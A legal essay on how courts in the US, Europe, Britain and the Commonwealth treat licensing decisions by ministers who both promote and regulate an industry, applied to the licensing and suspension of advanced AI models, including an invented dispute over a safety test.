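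It is less clear whether *Withrow* protects an agency that both promotes and regulates an industry. The judgment does not address that combination, so a government lawyer can cite it only by analogy. An investigator may become attached to a theory, but the job does not depend on a particular result, whereas an official with an export target does better if the licence is granted. *Withrow* has also been questioned on the combination it did address, investigating and adjudicating. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, a 2016 Supreme Court ruling on when a judge must step aside, raises a substantial question about one aspect of that combination in agencies. In *Williams*, a state chief justice took part in a death penalty case in which he had approved seeking that penalty years earlier, as district attorney.

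The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies act, goes further than the Constitution requires. In 1950, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* that one of the APA's fundamental purposes was to reduce the evils of making one person both prosecutor and judge. In a formal hearing under the APA, an agency employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not advise on the decision in that case or a factually related one, except publicly, as a witness or counsel. Investigators and prosecutors also may not supervise the hearing officer, and the officer may not privately consult anyone about a disputed fact.

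These rules have large gaps for AI. They apply only where another statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing. They exempt agency heads and applications for initial licences, which would include approval for a first release. Congress has also excluded most export control decisions from this part of the APA. The ban on advising covers only investigators and prosecutors, so even in a formal hearing it would not obviously apply to a trade official who wants a chip sale to succeed.

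### Suspending a model first and holding the hearing later

The US Constitution sometimes allows the government to act against a deployed model it thinks is dangerous before holding a hearing. The Fifth Amendment protects life, liberty and property, so a company must first show that it stands to lose one of these. A licence already in force usually counts as property, but an application for a discretionary licence usually does not.

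If the company passes that test, a court weighs three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure together with the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that the government could stop a man's disability benefits without first holding an evidentiary hearing.

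Suppose a future US statute required licences for advanced models, and the licensing body received reports on a Friday that criminals were using a licensed model to attack hospital networks. The private interest in avoiding a suspension would be heavy, because the developer would lose revenue each day and businesses that had built products on the model might stop working. That interest would be much weaker if the suspension lasted two days than if it were open-ended.

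The risk of a mistake depends on the evidence. Logs showing the attacks would be hard to dispute, but officials may misunderstand the technology. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered such a misunderstanding in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly because it believed the company could disable or alter its model during military operations. Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that it could not access or change a model once the department had deployed it. The judge found that Anthropic could readily have dispelled the misunderstanding if the department had notified it first.

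The government's interest would be strongest while the attacks continued. It could probably suspend the model that Friday, or preferably just the functions the attackers were using, and hear the developer afterwards. Telephoning the developer before issuing the order would still take very little effort. If testers had instead found a worrying ability three weeks earlier that nobody had yet misused, the licensing body would struggle to explain why it had no time to get the developer's written response first.

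Older cases support this distinction. *Procedural Due Process of Law, Civil (Update 2)*, a reference article, gives the destruction of diseased animals as an example of an emergency in which a later hearing is enough. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court let New York suspend a racehorse trainer before a full hearing, after a drug test on his horse, but found the law defective because it did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), a case about seized cars, the Court held that owners have a right to a timely hearing on whether they lose the property permanently, but not to a separate preliminary hearing. A developer might therefore get only the main hearing, with no quick interim hearing before it.

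In *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a remedy after the event can be enough when a state employee's random and unauthorised act causes the loss, because the state could not have foreseen the act and held a hearing in advance. A planned suspension power is different, because an agency that writes procedures for suspending models can foresee the need for a hearing.

Courts disagree about how much proof of urgency the government must offer to justify acting without a hearing. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a general appeal to national security did not excuse the government's failure to hear Anthropic before designating it a supply chain risk. Without a specific need for speed, the government had to notify the company, disclose the unclassified material and consider at least a written reply. In September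 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another statute. It also rejected Anthropic's due process argument, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and Anthropic has challenged the ruling. The Secretary of War had formally determined in that case that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports. Both cases concerned a company's exclusion from government supply chains, so neither settles how a court would treat an order to switch off a public model.

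### When a licence is a "civil right" in Europe

Article 6(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights also applies only to certain cases, namely criminal charges and decisions that determine a person's "civil rights and obligations". In those cases, everyone has the right to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial tribunal set up by law.

A dispute with the state can concern a civil right under Article 6. The European Court of Human Rights requires a genuine and serious dispute about a right that arguably exists in national law, and the outcome must directly decide that right. Licensing disputes often qualify because a business cannot operate without its licence. The court has applied Article 6 to a German doctor's authorisation to run a clinic and to a Swedish restaurant's licence to serve alcohol.

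The most instructive case for compute permits is *Benthem v Netherlands* (1985). A Dutch garage owner wanted to sell liquid petroleum gas to motorists, and his municipality gave him a licence. A public health inspector appealed to the Crown, which in practice meant the government. A section of the Council of State examined the appeal but could only advise the government, which made the final decision and refused the licence. The human rights court held that the licence concerned a civil right because the owner needed it to carry on part of his business and use his property. It found a breach because neither the advisers nor the government was a tribunal within the meaning of Article 6. A data centre developer who needs a pollution permit is in much the same position as the garage owner.

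An export licence is less certain to qualify. If national law leaves a minister free to refuse chip exports on foreign policy grounds, a company may have no right for the decision to determine. Neighbours can sometimes rely on Article 6. In *Ortenberg v Austria* (1994), the court accepted that an owner who feared building work next door would reduce the value of her land had a civil right at stake. But in *Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station failed because they had not shown a serious, specific and imminent danger to themselves. A resident complaining about noise from a data centre's cooling fans would probably have a stronger claim than one worried about AI's possible effects on society.

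Once Article 6 applies, the court uses the criteria from *Findlay v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about military courts that the House of Lords quoted in *Porter*. For independence, it considers how members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether the body appears independent. For impartiality, the members must be free from personal prejudice, and the tribunal must offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about its impartiality. A tribunal must also be able to give a binding decision. In *Van de Hurk v Netherlands* (1994), a Dutch tribunal failed this requirement because the government could deprive its judgments of effect, although it had never done so.

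A planning minister, who holds office only as long as the prime minister wishes, meets almost none of the independence criteria. That does not automatically breach Article 6, because a reviewing court with wide enough powers ("full jurisdiction") can cure the defect.

### The EU Charter

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights separates the duties of administrators from those of courts. Under Article 41, EU institutions must handle people's affairs impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. People have a right to be heard before an institution takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them, to see their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality, and to receive reasons for decisions. Article 41 binds the European Commission when it regulates AI models, but does not require it to be an independent tribunal. The article does not itself bind national ministries, although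 similar general principles of EU law do when ministries apply EU rules.

Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives anyone whose rights under EU law have been violated the right to an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal. Unlike Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, it is not limited to civil rights or criminal charges. An exporter who loses a licence under EU export control rules can therefore rely on Article 47 without first proving that the licence is a civil right.

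The AI Act applies these principles to general-purpose models by borrowing a procedure from the EU's product safety rules. Before ordering a restriction, the Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment. If urgency makes that impossible, the Commission may act first but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. US judges reach a similar result through *Mathews*, but the EU sets out its procedure in legislation, where companies can read it beforehand.

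### The rule of necessity

When every person with legal power to decide has a conflict, the rule of necessity says the designated decider may still act, because otherwise nobody could carry out the statute. The High Court of Australia, quoting an earlier judgment, explained the rule in terms of legislative intention, saying that nobody may use the rules of natural justice to frustrate a law that gives a task to a particular body.

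One of the appeals heard with *Ebner* shows why courts keep a rule of necessity. After an 18-day trial, an Australian judge inherited 2,400 shares in the bank that was a party to the case. An important witness had since died, so a new trial would have gone ahead without the witness's evidence. The state appeal court thought it necessary for the judge to give judgment even if the shares would otherwise have disqualified him. The High Court held that the shares did not disqualify him, so it did not need to rely on necessity.

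The rule of necessity could protect a science minister who must both promote AI and decide disputes under one Act. It helps a British planning minister with a personal conflict much less, because another minister can take the decision. The rule also explains why challenges to a whole department seldom succeed under common law. If the objection covers everyone the legislature has authorised to decide, the court will usually let one of them do so.

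European human rights law is stricter. In *Kingsley v United Kingdom*, the Gaming Board had revoked a casino executive's certificate of fitness after its members had apparently already formed a view of him. The English court relied partly on necessity, since only the Board could make the decision. In 2000 the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 6. It held, in a passage the House of Lords later quoted, that a reviewing court must be able to quash a biased decision and send the case to an impartial body. A state cannot avoid that duty by giving the decision only to a body with a conflict of interest.

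### Independence as a duty of government

The rules described so far apply to particular decisions, and a company usually invokes them after something has gone wrong. They do not generally give it a right to a regulator outside the government. A legislature has to provide that, and two judgments against Germany show how much a statute's wording can matter.

The first, C-518/07, concerned data protection. The German states had placed the authorities that supervised private companies' use of personal data under government oversight. EU law required these authorities to act with "complete independence". Germany argued that this meant independence from the companies they supervised, and that democratic government required ministers to remain responsible for the authorities. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the mere risk of political influence was enough for a breach,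 without proof that a minister had interfered in a case, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to what its overseers wanted.

The court also explained that a government might interfere because it was a partner in a project that used the data, or because it wanted to favour companies important to its economy. Both motives exist in AI policy. On democracy, the court pointed out that a parliament could still appoint the heads of an independent authority, define its powers and require it to report, and that courts could review the legality of its decisions.

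The second judgment, C-718/18, concerned the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator that Germany now plans to make its main AI authority. German law let the federal government fix detailed rules on how the regulator set the terms and charges for using energy networks. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that EU energy directives reserved those tasks for the regulator. The government could still set general energy policy, but it could not direct how the regulator performed its duties, even through published, generally applicable rules. Germany amended its energy law in 2023 to comply.

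In both cases the court relied on legislation written for one sector. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to be independent but omits the word "complete", which the court emphasised in 2010. A government with an AI authority inside a ministry could argue that the omission was deliberate. A challenger could reply that a ministry has the same reasons to favour important companies as the German states had. The Court of Justice has not yet decided which reading is right.

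## When may a minister decide a disputed application?

Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a minister who is not independent may still decide a disputed application if a court with "full jurisdiction" can review the decision. How wide the court's powers must be depends mainly on what the parties disagree about. Judges have left ministers largely free to decide what the public interest requires, but have demanded stronger safeguards when the outcome depends on a disputed fact.

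The full-jurisdiction test began in cases about disciplining doctors. In *Le Compte, Van Leuven and De Meyere v Belgium* (1981), a professional tribunal had suspended three doctors, who could appeal only on points of law. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg found this inadequate because the appeal court could not correct mistakes of fact or consider whether the penalty was disproportionate. Two years later, in *Albert and Le Compte v Belgium*, the Strasbourg court held that states must either ensure that the first decision-maker satisfies Article 6 or allow a court with "full jurisdiction" to control the decision.

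### Benthem: no court above the government

Albert Benthem, the Dutch garage owner, had no such court. His municipality had attached 56 safety conditions to his gas licence, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Benthem v. the Netherlands* (1985). The health inspector who appealed to the Crown thought the nearby houses were too close. A senior environment official first advised adding more conditions, but in 1978 decided that the site was unsuitable. Until the ministry had the revised national safety standards it was waiting for, the official wanted no more than 25 houses within 150 metres of a gas tank or pump, and none within 25 metres. Benthem objected, without success, that this interim standard lacked a sound technical basis.

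The Dutch government argued that the system worked like a court in practice, because a section of the Council of State had heard both sides and examined the facts and the law, and ministers very rarely departed from its advice. The European Court of Human Rights replied that ministers were free to stop following that advice. The government had the power to decide but was not independent, because the responsible minister was the superior of both the inspector who had brought the appeal and the official who had supplied the technical report. No court could review the decision.

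Six of the seventeen judges dissented. They thought the dispute was about whether gas sales at the site were compatible with the community's interests, and that it affected Benthem's private rights only indirectly. The judgment caused more commotion in the Netherlands than any earlier Strasbourg ruling, according to *The Benthem Case and its Aftermath in the Netherlands* (2009), and the Dutch later gave such disputes to the courts.

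Under *Benthem*, a minister may make the first decision on a licence application, but not the final one. The judgment did not settle how thorough the review of the minister's decision must be.

### Bryan: limited review can be enough

In 1989, a council in Cheshire ordered John Bryan, a farmer, to demolish two brick buildings he had put up without applying for planning permission. Bryan said that they were barns, which the rules allowed him to build without applying, and he was storing hay in them by the time a planning inspector assessed them. The inspector noted the Georgian-style windows, the domestic eaves and a supposed doorway that began almost at waist height, and concluded that the buildings looked like the start of a small housing estate.

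Bryan could appeal to the High Court only on points of law. His lawyers dropped the argument about barns, apparently because the judge could not re-examine the facts (*Bryan v. the United Kingdom*, European Court of Human Rights, 1995). The remaining issues were mostly about policy, such as how strictly to protect the green belt, the land around towns that planners try to keep open.

The Strasbourg court held that the inspector was not an independent tribunal, because the minister could take the case away from him at any time before he decided it. It still found no breach, because the High Court's review of his decision was sufficient. In reaching that view, it considered the subject matter of the decision, how the inspector had reached it, and the content of the dispute. Planning was a specialised field, and the inspector had followed a fair procedure much like a court's. The High Court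 could not substitute its own view, but it could set aside a decision that was irrational, ignored something relevant or had no evidence to support it.

The court added that this would have been enough even if Bryan had pursued the argument about barns. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the court did, had rejected Bryan's complaint by eleven votes to five. The five dissenters thought he should have had an independent ruling on whether the buildings were barns, because that question did not involve the public interest.

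Nicolas Bratza, a member of the Commission's majority, argued influentially that a decision-maker can be independent enough for one question but not for another. An inspector had to apply the minister's policies, so he was no more independent than the minister on policy. But the inspector had no connection with either party and based his factual findings only on the evidence before him.

### Alconbury: the dispute in the High Court

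*Bryan* concerned an inspector, and it was unclear whether the same reasoning protected a minister. Four English disputes raised that question in 2000, soon after the Human Rights Act let British courts apply Article 6 directly:

- At Alconbury, near Huntingdon, a developer wanted to build up to 650,300 square metres of warehousing on a former American air base, under its profit-sharing deal with the Ministry of Defence.
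- On Canvey Island, in Essex, a company called Holding & Barnes wanted to store and auction damaged cars near gas storage tanks. The council was ready to approve the plan, but the state's Health and Safety Executive objected.
- Premier Leisure wanted to build a fitness centre on green belt land, also in Essex. The council was again ready to approve.
- Legal & General owned land near Newbury that the Highways Agency wanted for a new road junction. The agency was part of the minister's own department, so he would decide whether it could build the road and take the land.

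The minister, the Secretary of State for the Environment, Transport and the Regions, had taken over the first three cases and was the only person who could lawfully decide the fourth. He did not claim to be independent or impartial. He relied on the High Court's power to review his decisions.

In December 2000, two judges sitting as a Divisional Court of the England and Wales High Court ruled against the minister in *Holding & Barnes Plc v Legal & General Assurance Society Ltd* (2000). They accepted that English common law allowed a minister to decide cases in which his own policy was at stake, because Parliament had given him the task. But Article 6 required them to ask whether Parliament's scheme was fair, and they concluded that he could not be "both policy maker and decision taker". The defence ministry's financial interest made the position at Alconbury worse. In the road case, they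 held that the minister was a party to the dispute as well as its judge.

The government also argued that the officials who handled decisions were separate enough from those who promoted schemes. The judges were not persuaded, and asked how anyone could identify the impartial officials in a department, or how those officials could reassure the public when their superiors were not impartial.

The judges then considered whether judicial review could cure the problem. They had no complaint about the public inquiries, and said that limited review would have been enough if the inspectors had made the final decisions. But after an inquiry, the minister received legal and policy advice and a recommendation from officials, none of which the parties saw, and then made up his own mind. If a court set his decision aside, the case would go back to him. The judges concluded that review was not enough,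 but said they were not pleased to do so because the system had generally worked well. They did not want judges to take planning decisions, and suggested that inspectors could take them while following government policy.

### The Lords' reversal and the argument from democratic accountability

The case went straight to Britain's highest court, the House of Lords, where all five judges reversed the ruling in May 2001 (*R (Alconbury Developments Ltd) v Secretary of State for the Environment*). Premier Leisure's case was not part of the appeal.

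Lord Hoffmann gave the fullest defence of the minister's role. He first separated basic rights, which independent courts must protect even against a majority, from the many everyday decisions about resources and land. The European Convention itself allows states to control the use of property in the general interest, and he thought democratically accountable people should decide what that interest is.

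Lord Hoffmann next denied that a planning decision resembles a lawsuit. A judge in a lawsuit decides between the rights of two parties. But when a developer and its neighbours argue about an airfield, the wider public also has an interest in jobs, roads and the environment, and the minister must consider it. He took this idea from a 1947 judgment by Lord Greene, who had called the public the third party who is not present. The dissenters in *Benthem* had made a similar point. Lord Hoffmann would have liked to say that such decisions did not determine anyone's civil rights, but he accepted that the Strasbourg cases had gone too far the other way for him to do so.

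He therefore relied on the meaning of full jurisdiction, which he defined in his speech, published by Estates Gazette, as "full jurisdiction to deal with the case as the nature of the decision requires". On a question of policy, judicial review was enough. Letting judges substitute their own view of the public interest would be "profoundly undemocratic".

This is a convincing reason for keeping judges out of planning policy, but the High Court had suggested that inspectors, rather than judges, decide the cases and apply the minister's policies. That would have preserved a good deal of democratic control. The Lords thought it would still give officials too much power. Lord Nolan predicted chaos if a body with no central electoral accountability took over the minister's cases, and Lord Clyde objected to giving decisions of national importance to people who answered to no one.

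The Lords' answer is strongest for large and unusual projects. No written policy could have settled in advance whether up to 7,000 jobs at Alconbury justified the effect on people living nearby, so whoever decided that would in effect be making policy. The answer is weaker for routine cases in which existing policy gives a fairly clear answer, though ministers left almost all of those to others. Each year they called in about 130 of some 500,000 planning applications, and recovered about 100 of some 13,000 appeals, to decide themselves. Ministers' accountability for an individual decision is also limited in practice. MPs can question a minister about an airfield, but few people will vote in a general election on that alone.

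### Who found the facts

Accountability to voters does not settle questions of fact, so for those the Lords relied on the inspector's public inquiry and report. Under the inquiry rules, a minister who wanted to reject the inspector's recommendation because they disagreed with a material finding of fact had to tell the parties why and let them reply in writing. If the minister wanted to rely on new evidence, the parties could ask for the inquiry to be reopened.

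Lord Slynn also said that the official who advised on the Alconbury decision worked apart from the planning caseworkers, did not discuss the merits with others, and saw only the inquiry evidence and any later comments from the parties. He counted such precautions as safeguards but agreed with the High Court that they did not make the department impartial.

The Lords did not object to ministers taking policy advice in private. Lord Hoffmann said that a minister who consults civil servants is advising himself. But the parties had to have a chance to comment on significant new facts. In an AI licensing case, a minister could therefore keep advice about national strategy private, but would have to disclose a test result that the developer had not seen, subject to any protection for secret material.

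Judicial review was the other safeguard. A court could set aside a decision if the minister misread the law, ignored something relevant, relied on something irrelevant, followed an unfair procedure or reached a perverse result. Lord Slynn would also have let a court intervene if the minister had misunderstood or been unaware of "an established and relevant fact". This ground went beyond the traditional ones, but he would have reached the same conclusion without it.

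The judges gave different weight to the inquiry. Lord Hoffmann thought that safeguards such as the inspector's independence mattered for findings of fact but not for policy. Lord Slynn considered the whole procedure relevant, even though the minister was applying policy at the end. On Lord Slynn's approach, a licensing system without an inquiry could be challenged even when the parties disagreed mostly about policy.

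The minister had not yet decided any of these cases, and the Lords did not accept that the defence ministry's money or the department's promotion of the road disqualified him in advance. If he wrongly counted the money as a reason to grant permission, a court could quash that decision. *Alconbury* therefore upholds the system in principle but does not protect every decision a conflicted minister might make within it.

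### The Strasbourg follow-up

Holding & Barnes took its complaint to the European Court of Human Rights and lost again. In *Holding and Barnes Plc v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the court unanimously declared the complaint "manifestly ill-founded", so the case did not go to a full hearing. Nicolas Bratza, whose earlier opinion Lord Hoffmann had relied on, was one of the seven judges. By then the company had cut back its plans, and the minister had approved the amended application.

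After listing the company's right to an inquiry, the inspector's report, the duty to consult before departing from factual findings, and the grounds of judicial review, the Strasbourg judges saw no important difference between a decision by an inspector, as in *Bryan*, and one by the minister. Their reasoning is closer to Lord Slynn's than to Lord Hoffmann's. A government that wants to rely on *Alconbury* for AI licences would be safer if it copied this procedure as well as letting a minister decide.

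### Tsfayo, Ali and Ramos Nunes: when facts decide the case

*Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006) shows where judicial review is too weak. Tiga Tsfayo missed the deadline for renewing her housing benefit and asked for back payments, which required her to show good cause for the delay. She said she had not known anything was wrong until her landlord took action over the unpaid rent. A review board of local councillors did not believe her and rejected the claim.

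The Strasbourg court found a breach of Article 6. The board had decided a simple question of fact, mainly by judging whether Tsfayo was truthful, which required neither specialist knowledge nor a view about policy. Its members also belonged to the council that would have had to pay her. The High Court could have quashed an irrational finding, but it could not rehear the evidence and decide for itself whether to believe her, so nobody independent of the council decided the question on which her claim depended.

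*Ali v United Kingdom* (2015) looks similar but had the opposite outcome. Birmingham's council offered a home to Fazia Ali, a homeless mother, and she turned it down. The council then treated its duty to house her as finished, which it could do only if it had warned her in writing about the consequences of a refusal. She said she never received the letter. A council officer decided that she had, and the courts would not reopen that finding.

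The Strasbourg court held that Article 6 applied but had not been breached. The officer had to decide several questions, including whether the letter had arrived, whether the home was suitable and whether Ali should have accepted it. The court saw the finding about the letter as incidental to the broader judgements. It also considered the procedural safeguards and the purpose of the scheme, which had to deal with many small cases cheaply and fairly.

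The two judgments are hard to reconcile completely. In both, an authority with an interest in the outcome disbelieved a claimant about a plain fact, and the claimant lost as a result. The letter was not incidental for Ali, who would have won if the officer had believed her. The reasoning in *Ali* could encourage a government to combine a factual question with several policy questions in one decision and then argue for lighter review of the whole.

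The court's Grand Chamber, which hears its most important cases, took a stricter approach in *Ramos Nunes de Carvalho e Sá v Portugal* (2018). A judicial council had disciplined a Portuguese judge, partly for allegedly calling an inspector a liar on the telephone, which she denied. Portugal's Supreme Court said it could check whether the council's findings were reasonable but could not establish the facts again, and it refused her a public hearing. The Grand Chamber found a breach because the disputed facts were decisive, the penalties could seriously damage the judge's career, and nobody had heard her evidence in person.

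The Grand Chamber kept the factors from *Bryan* and did not require every court to rehear every fact. But its judgment makes it harder to defend a system in which a company faces severe consequences, denies the decisive facts and never gets a proper hearing on them. The case concerned a disciplinary penalty, so a government could argue that an ordinary licence refusal does not require as full a hearing.

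### Telling policy from fact

These cases support a practical way to separate policy judgement from disputed fact. If the two sides would still disagree about what to do even if they agreed on everything that had happened and was likely to happen, the dispute is one of policy, and a minister may settle it subject to judicial review. At Alconbury, people could agree on the number of jobs and lorries and still differ about whether the scheme was worthwhile. If knowing the facts would end the dispute, as in *Tsfayo*, it is factual.

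A minister may decide a case with disputed facts if someone sufficiently independent has first heard both sides on them. Without such a hearing, the minister's decision is harder to defend the more the outcome depends on the disputed fact, and harder still if the fact-finder works for one of the parties. Specialist knowledge is a reason for judges to show restraint, but it does not make the specialist independent.

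Many technical questions fall between policy and fact, as Benthem's licence illustrates. Anyone could count the houses within 150 metres of his gas tank, but engineers might disagree about how far an explosion would reach. How much danger the neighbours should have to accept was a policy question. The official's interim standard combined all three in two distances and a number of houses.

### A refusal based on a disputed AI safety test

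British courts have not yet applied these judgments to a licence for an AI model. The analysis below is an original application of them to an invented case, and a court might disagree with it.

Under a future British statute, the technology secretary licenses advanced models, and a developer called Hollin applies to release one. The ministry's testing institute recruits 40 volunteers with no scientific training and gives them harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a biological weapon. It randomly gives half of them Hollin's model and the other half only a search engine. Nine of the 20 people with the model succeed, compared with five of the 20 without it. The minister refuses the licence because the model would give dangerous help to novices.

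Hollin might say that the institute tested an early version without the final safeguards. Whether it did is a question of fact. Hollin might also say that the difference between nine and five was luck. If the model had made no difference and the same 14 people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would still have put nine or more of them in the model's group about 16% of the time. That probability is a matter of calculation, but whether to refuse a licence on evidence of that strength is partly a policy choice.

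A third objection might be that success at harmless tasks does not show that anyone could make a weapon, and biologists could reasonably disagree about whether it does. Finally, Hollin might argue that the model's value to medical research outweighs the danger. A minister is entitled to reject that argument even if many scientists accept it.

The minister could make some of the factual dispute irrelevant by adopting a cautious policy, such as refusing a licence unless tests rule out serious help to novices. Weak evidence would then count against Hollin. A government may reasonably choose to be this careful about biological weapons, but the minister should adopt the policy before the test. Announcing it only after Hollin had found flaws in the experiment would look like a way to avoid answering them. Lord Clyde also said in *Alconbury* that a policy must leave room for the particular circumstances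 of a case.

The government's testing institute is more like the Health and Safety Executive at Canvey Island than a planning inspector, though the government might compare it to an inspector. The Executive was an expert body with evidence against the project, and an inspector would have heard that evidence alongside the company's. Hollin has had no such hearing. The institute designed the test, marked the results and advised the minister, and nobody outside the ministry has examined its work.

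If Hollin disputes only the weight the minister gave to safety, judicial review should be enough. It should also be enough if records clearly show that the institute tested the wrong version, because a court can correct a mistake about an established fact. A dispute about how the institute marked the volunteers' work is more difficult, because the facts are not established and a judge on review would not normally mark the answers again.

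The government would rely on *Bryan* and *Ali*, arguing that the subject is specialised and that the test was one part of a wider judgement about public safety. Hollin would rely on *Tsfayo* and *Ramos Nunes*, because the test result was decisive and the company had no independent hearing about it. Hollin probably has the better argument if the minister would have granted the licence but for the test. The government could greatly improve its position by asking an independent assessor to hear both sides about the test, with any details that could help someone make a weapon heard in private. The minister would then have to notify Hollin before rejecting the assessor's findings, but would still decide how much risk the public should bear.

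A ministry that promotes AI has more reason to play down a danger than to exaggerate it, unless it is backing one of Hollin's rivals. But if the minister approved the model despite the test, the decision would be harder to challenge than a refusal. Hollin would have no complaint, and members of the public who feared an attack would struggle to use Article 6, for the same reason as the nuclear power station's neighbours in *Balmer-Schafroth*. They might still seek ordinary judicial review, but the court would be unlikely to decide whether the test was right.

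## What if the decision-maker has backed the project or stands to gain?

Judges usually allow a minister to decide on a project that he or she has spoken in favour of. They are stricter when the government applies to itself for permission, and strictest when the decision-maker would gain money from a particular decision. *Alconbury* left much of this unsettled, because the minister had not yet decided any of the cases.

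### Ministers who had declared their support

In May 1946 Lewis Silkin, Britain's planning minister, spoke at a public meeting in Stevenage, which the government wanted to make the first of several new towns to relieve crowding in London. Parliament had not yet passed the bill that would let him choose the sites. When residents jeered, he replied, "It is no good your jeering: it is going to be done". After the bill became law, he published a draft order. An inspector from his ministry heard objections for two days, and Silkin confirmed the order in November.

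Local property owners asked the courts to quash the order. The trial judge concluded that Silkin had closed his mind, partly because of the speech and partly because he had confirmed the order before anyone had settled the town's water supply and sewage disposal. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling. In *Franklin and Others v. The Minister of Town and Country Planning* (1947), Lord Thankerton went further in the minister's favour in the House of Lords. He held that Silkin's task was purely administrative, so the word "bias" did not apply, and the only question was whether Silkin had genuinely considered the objections and the inspector's report.

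Lord Thankerton thought that Silkin, the minister, had considered the objections. The speech was political, and a politician could make it and still weigh objections later. The ministry had also answered the main objections in a letter of fourteen paragraphs, and none of the water authorities had called the scheme impracticable. Silkin swore that he had considered everything carefully, and the House of Lords criticised the trial judge for ignoring that statement. Half a century later, in *Porter v Magill*, the House of Lords did not give the auditor's assurances the same weight.

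Since the 1960s English courts have applied the rules of fairness to administrative decisions too, so a minister could no longer win just by calling the task administrative. The practical question in *Franklin*, whether anything the objectors said could still have changed the minister's mind, is still relevant, and courts elsewhere have asked much the same thing.

New Zealand's judges made it hard to prove that ministers had closed their minds before a decision. In 1981 the government wanted an aluminium smelter at Aramoana, near Dunedin, and used the National Development Act's "fast track" procedure for the permits. Opponents argued that ministers had decided long before they formally considered the Act's criteria. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge in *CREEDNZ Inc v Governor-General* (1981). One of the judges, Ivor Richardson, wrote that opponents would have to prove that the ministers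 were not open to persuasion and had merely gone through the motions. A government that has negotiated over a large project will naturally have a view of it by the time of the formal decision.

Proof of that kind is usually in private papers. According to the newspaper report *Court rules against Govt*, in June 1981 the same court had unanimously ordered the government to produce the Cabinet papers on the smelter, after the government's lawyer complained that the litigation would open up the entire workings of Cabinet. A company trying to show that ministers had closed their minds about an AI licence would need similar records, and courts do not often order a government to produce them.

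An earlier New Zealand judgment, *Lower Hutt City Council v Bank* (1974), gives a more useful description of what an open mind requires. A council hearing objections to its own proposal does not have to be as impartial as a court, but it must be able to "go back on" the proposal if the objectors persuade it. This suggests that a decision-maker's commitments matter more than their speeches. A minister who has called a data centre vital can still refuse it with few consequences, but one who has signed a contract promising the developer a permit by a fixed date may have to pay damages.

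Ministers have also defeated legal challenges to their decisions about individuals. Jia Legeng, a Chinese citizen living in Australia, went to prison for rape and other offences against a former partner. Officials refused him a visa on character grounds, but a tribunal with the power to decide the merits found twice that he was of good character. The immigration minister then said in a radio interview that he did not believe people were of good character if they had committed "significant criminal offences involving penal servitude". This misstated the law, which required him to weigh other evidence as well. Eight weeks later, the minister cancelled Jia's visa.

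In *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Jia* (2001), the High Court of Australia reversed a lower court's finding of actual bias by the minister. The minister's officials had given him a paper setting out evidence on both sides, including the support Jia had from people who knew him. In a letter to the tribunal's president, the minister had called the seriousness of a crime "an important consideration", which implies that there are others. Two of the judges, Murray Gleeson and William Gummow, added that courts may need to consider a minister's political role and accountability when judging the minister's conduct. The official law report, *Minister for Immigration v Jia Legeng*, records the principle that natural justice does not require a decision-maker to be free of any inclination.

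*Jia* is the most generous of these rulings to the decision-maker, because it concerned one man's character rather than where to put a town or a smelter. Jia had won his merits appeal twice, but the minister used a separate statutory power to reach the opposite result, and the judges did not consider this an abuse. A developer that wins a merits appeal over an AI model is therefore secure only if the minister has no other power to block the model.

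A provincial environment minister in Canada had a legal and financial reason to prefer one outcome. Imperial Oil had run a petroleum depot at Lévis, Québec, until 1973. A developer cleaned up the land using a method the minister's department had approved, and houses were built there. In 1994 residents found oil in the soil again, and several sued, alleging among other things that the department had supervised the clean-up negligently. The minister then ordered Imperial to pay for a study of the contamination. Imperial complained that he was trying to protect himself from the lawsuits.

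In *Imperial Oil Ltd. v. Quebec (Minister of the Environment)* (2003), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order. The minister was managing an environmental programme, not judging a case between two parties, so he did not have to be as impartial as a judge. He had to give notice, consider Imperial's reply carefully and explain his decision, and he had done so. He was defending the public interest and could properly prefer a solution that saved public money.

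An AI ministry could be in the same position. Suppose its testers clear a model, criminals use it to steal from thousands of people, and some of the victims sue the ministry. *Imperial Oil* suggests that the lawsuit alone would not disqualify the minister from ordering the developer to pay for an investigation. But Imperial had been able to appeal on the merits to a provincial tribunal, which examined the evidence and upheld the order. Without such an appeal, nobody outside the ministry would check whether the order was really about the model.

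### When support goes too far

Two Indian judgments reported in 1959 concerned who in a government may hear objections to the government's own scheme. Andhra Pradesh wanted its state transport corporation to take over bus routes in Krishna district from private operators. The operators had a statutory right to submit objections to the state government. The senior civil servant in charge of the transport department heard the objections, and the chief minister, who was also responsible for transport, then approved the scheme.

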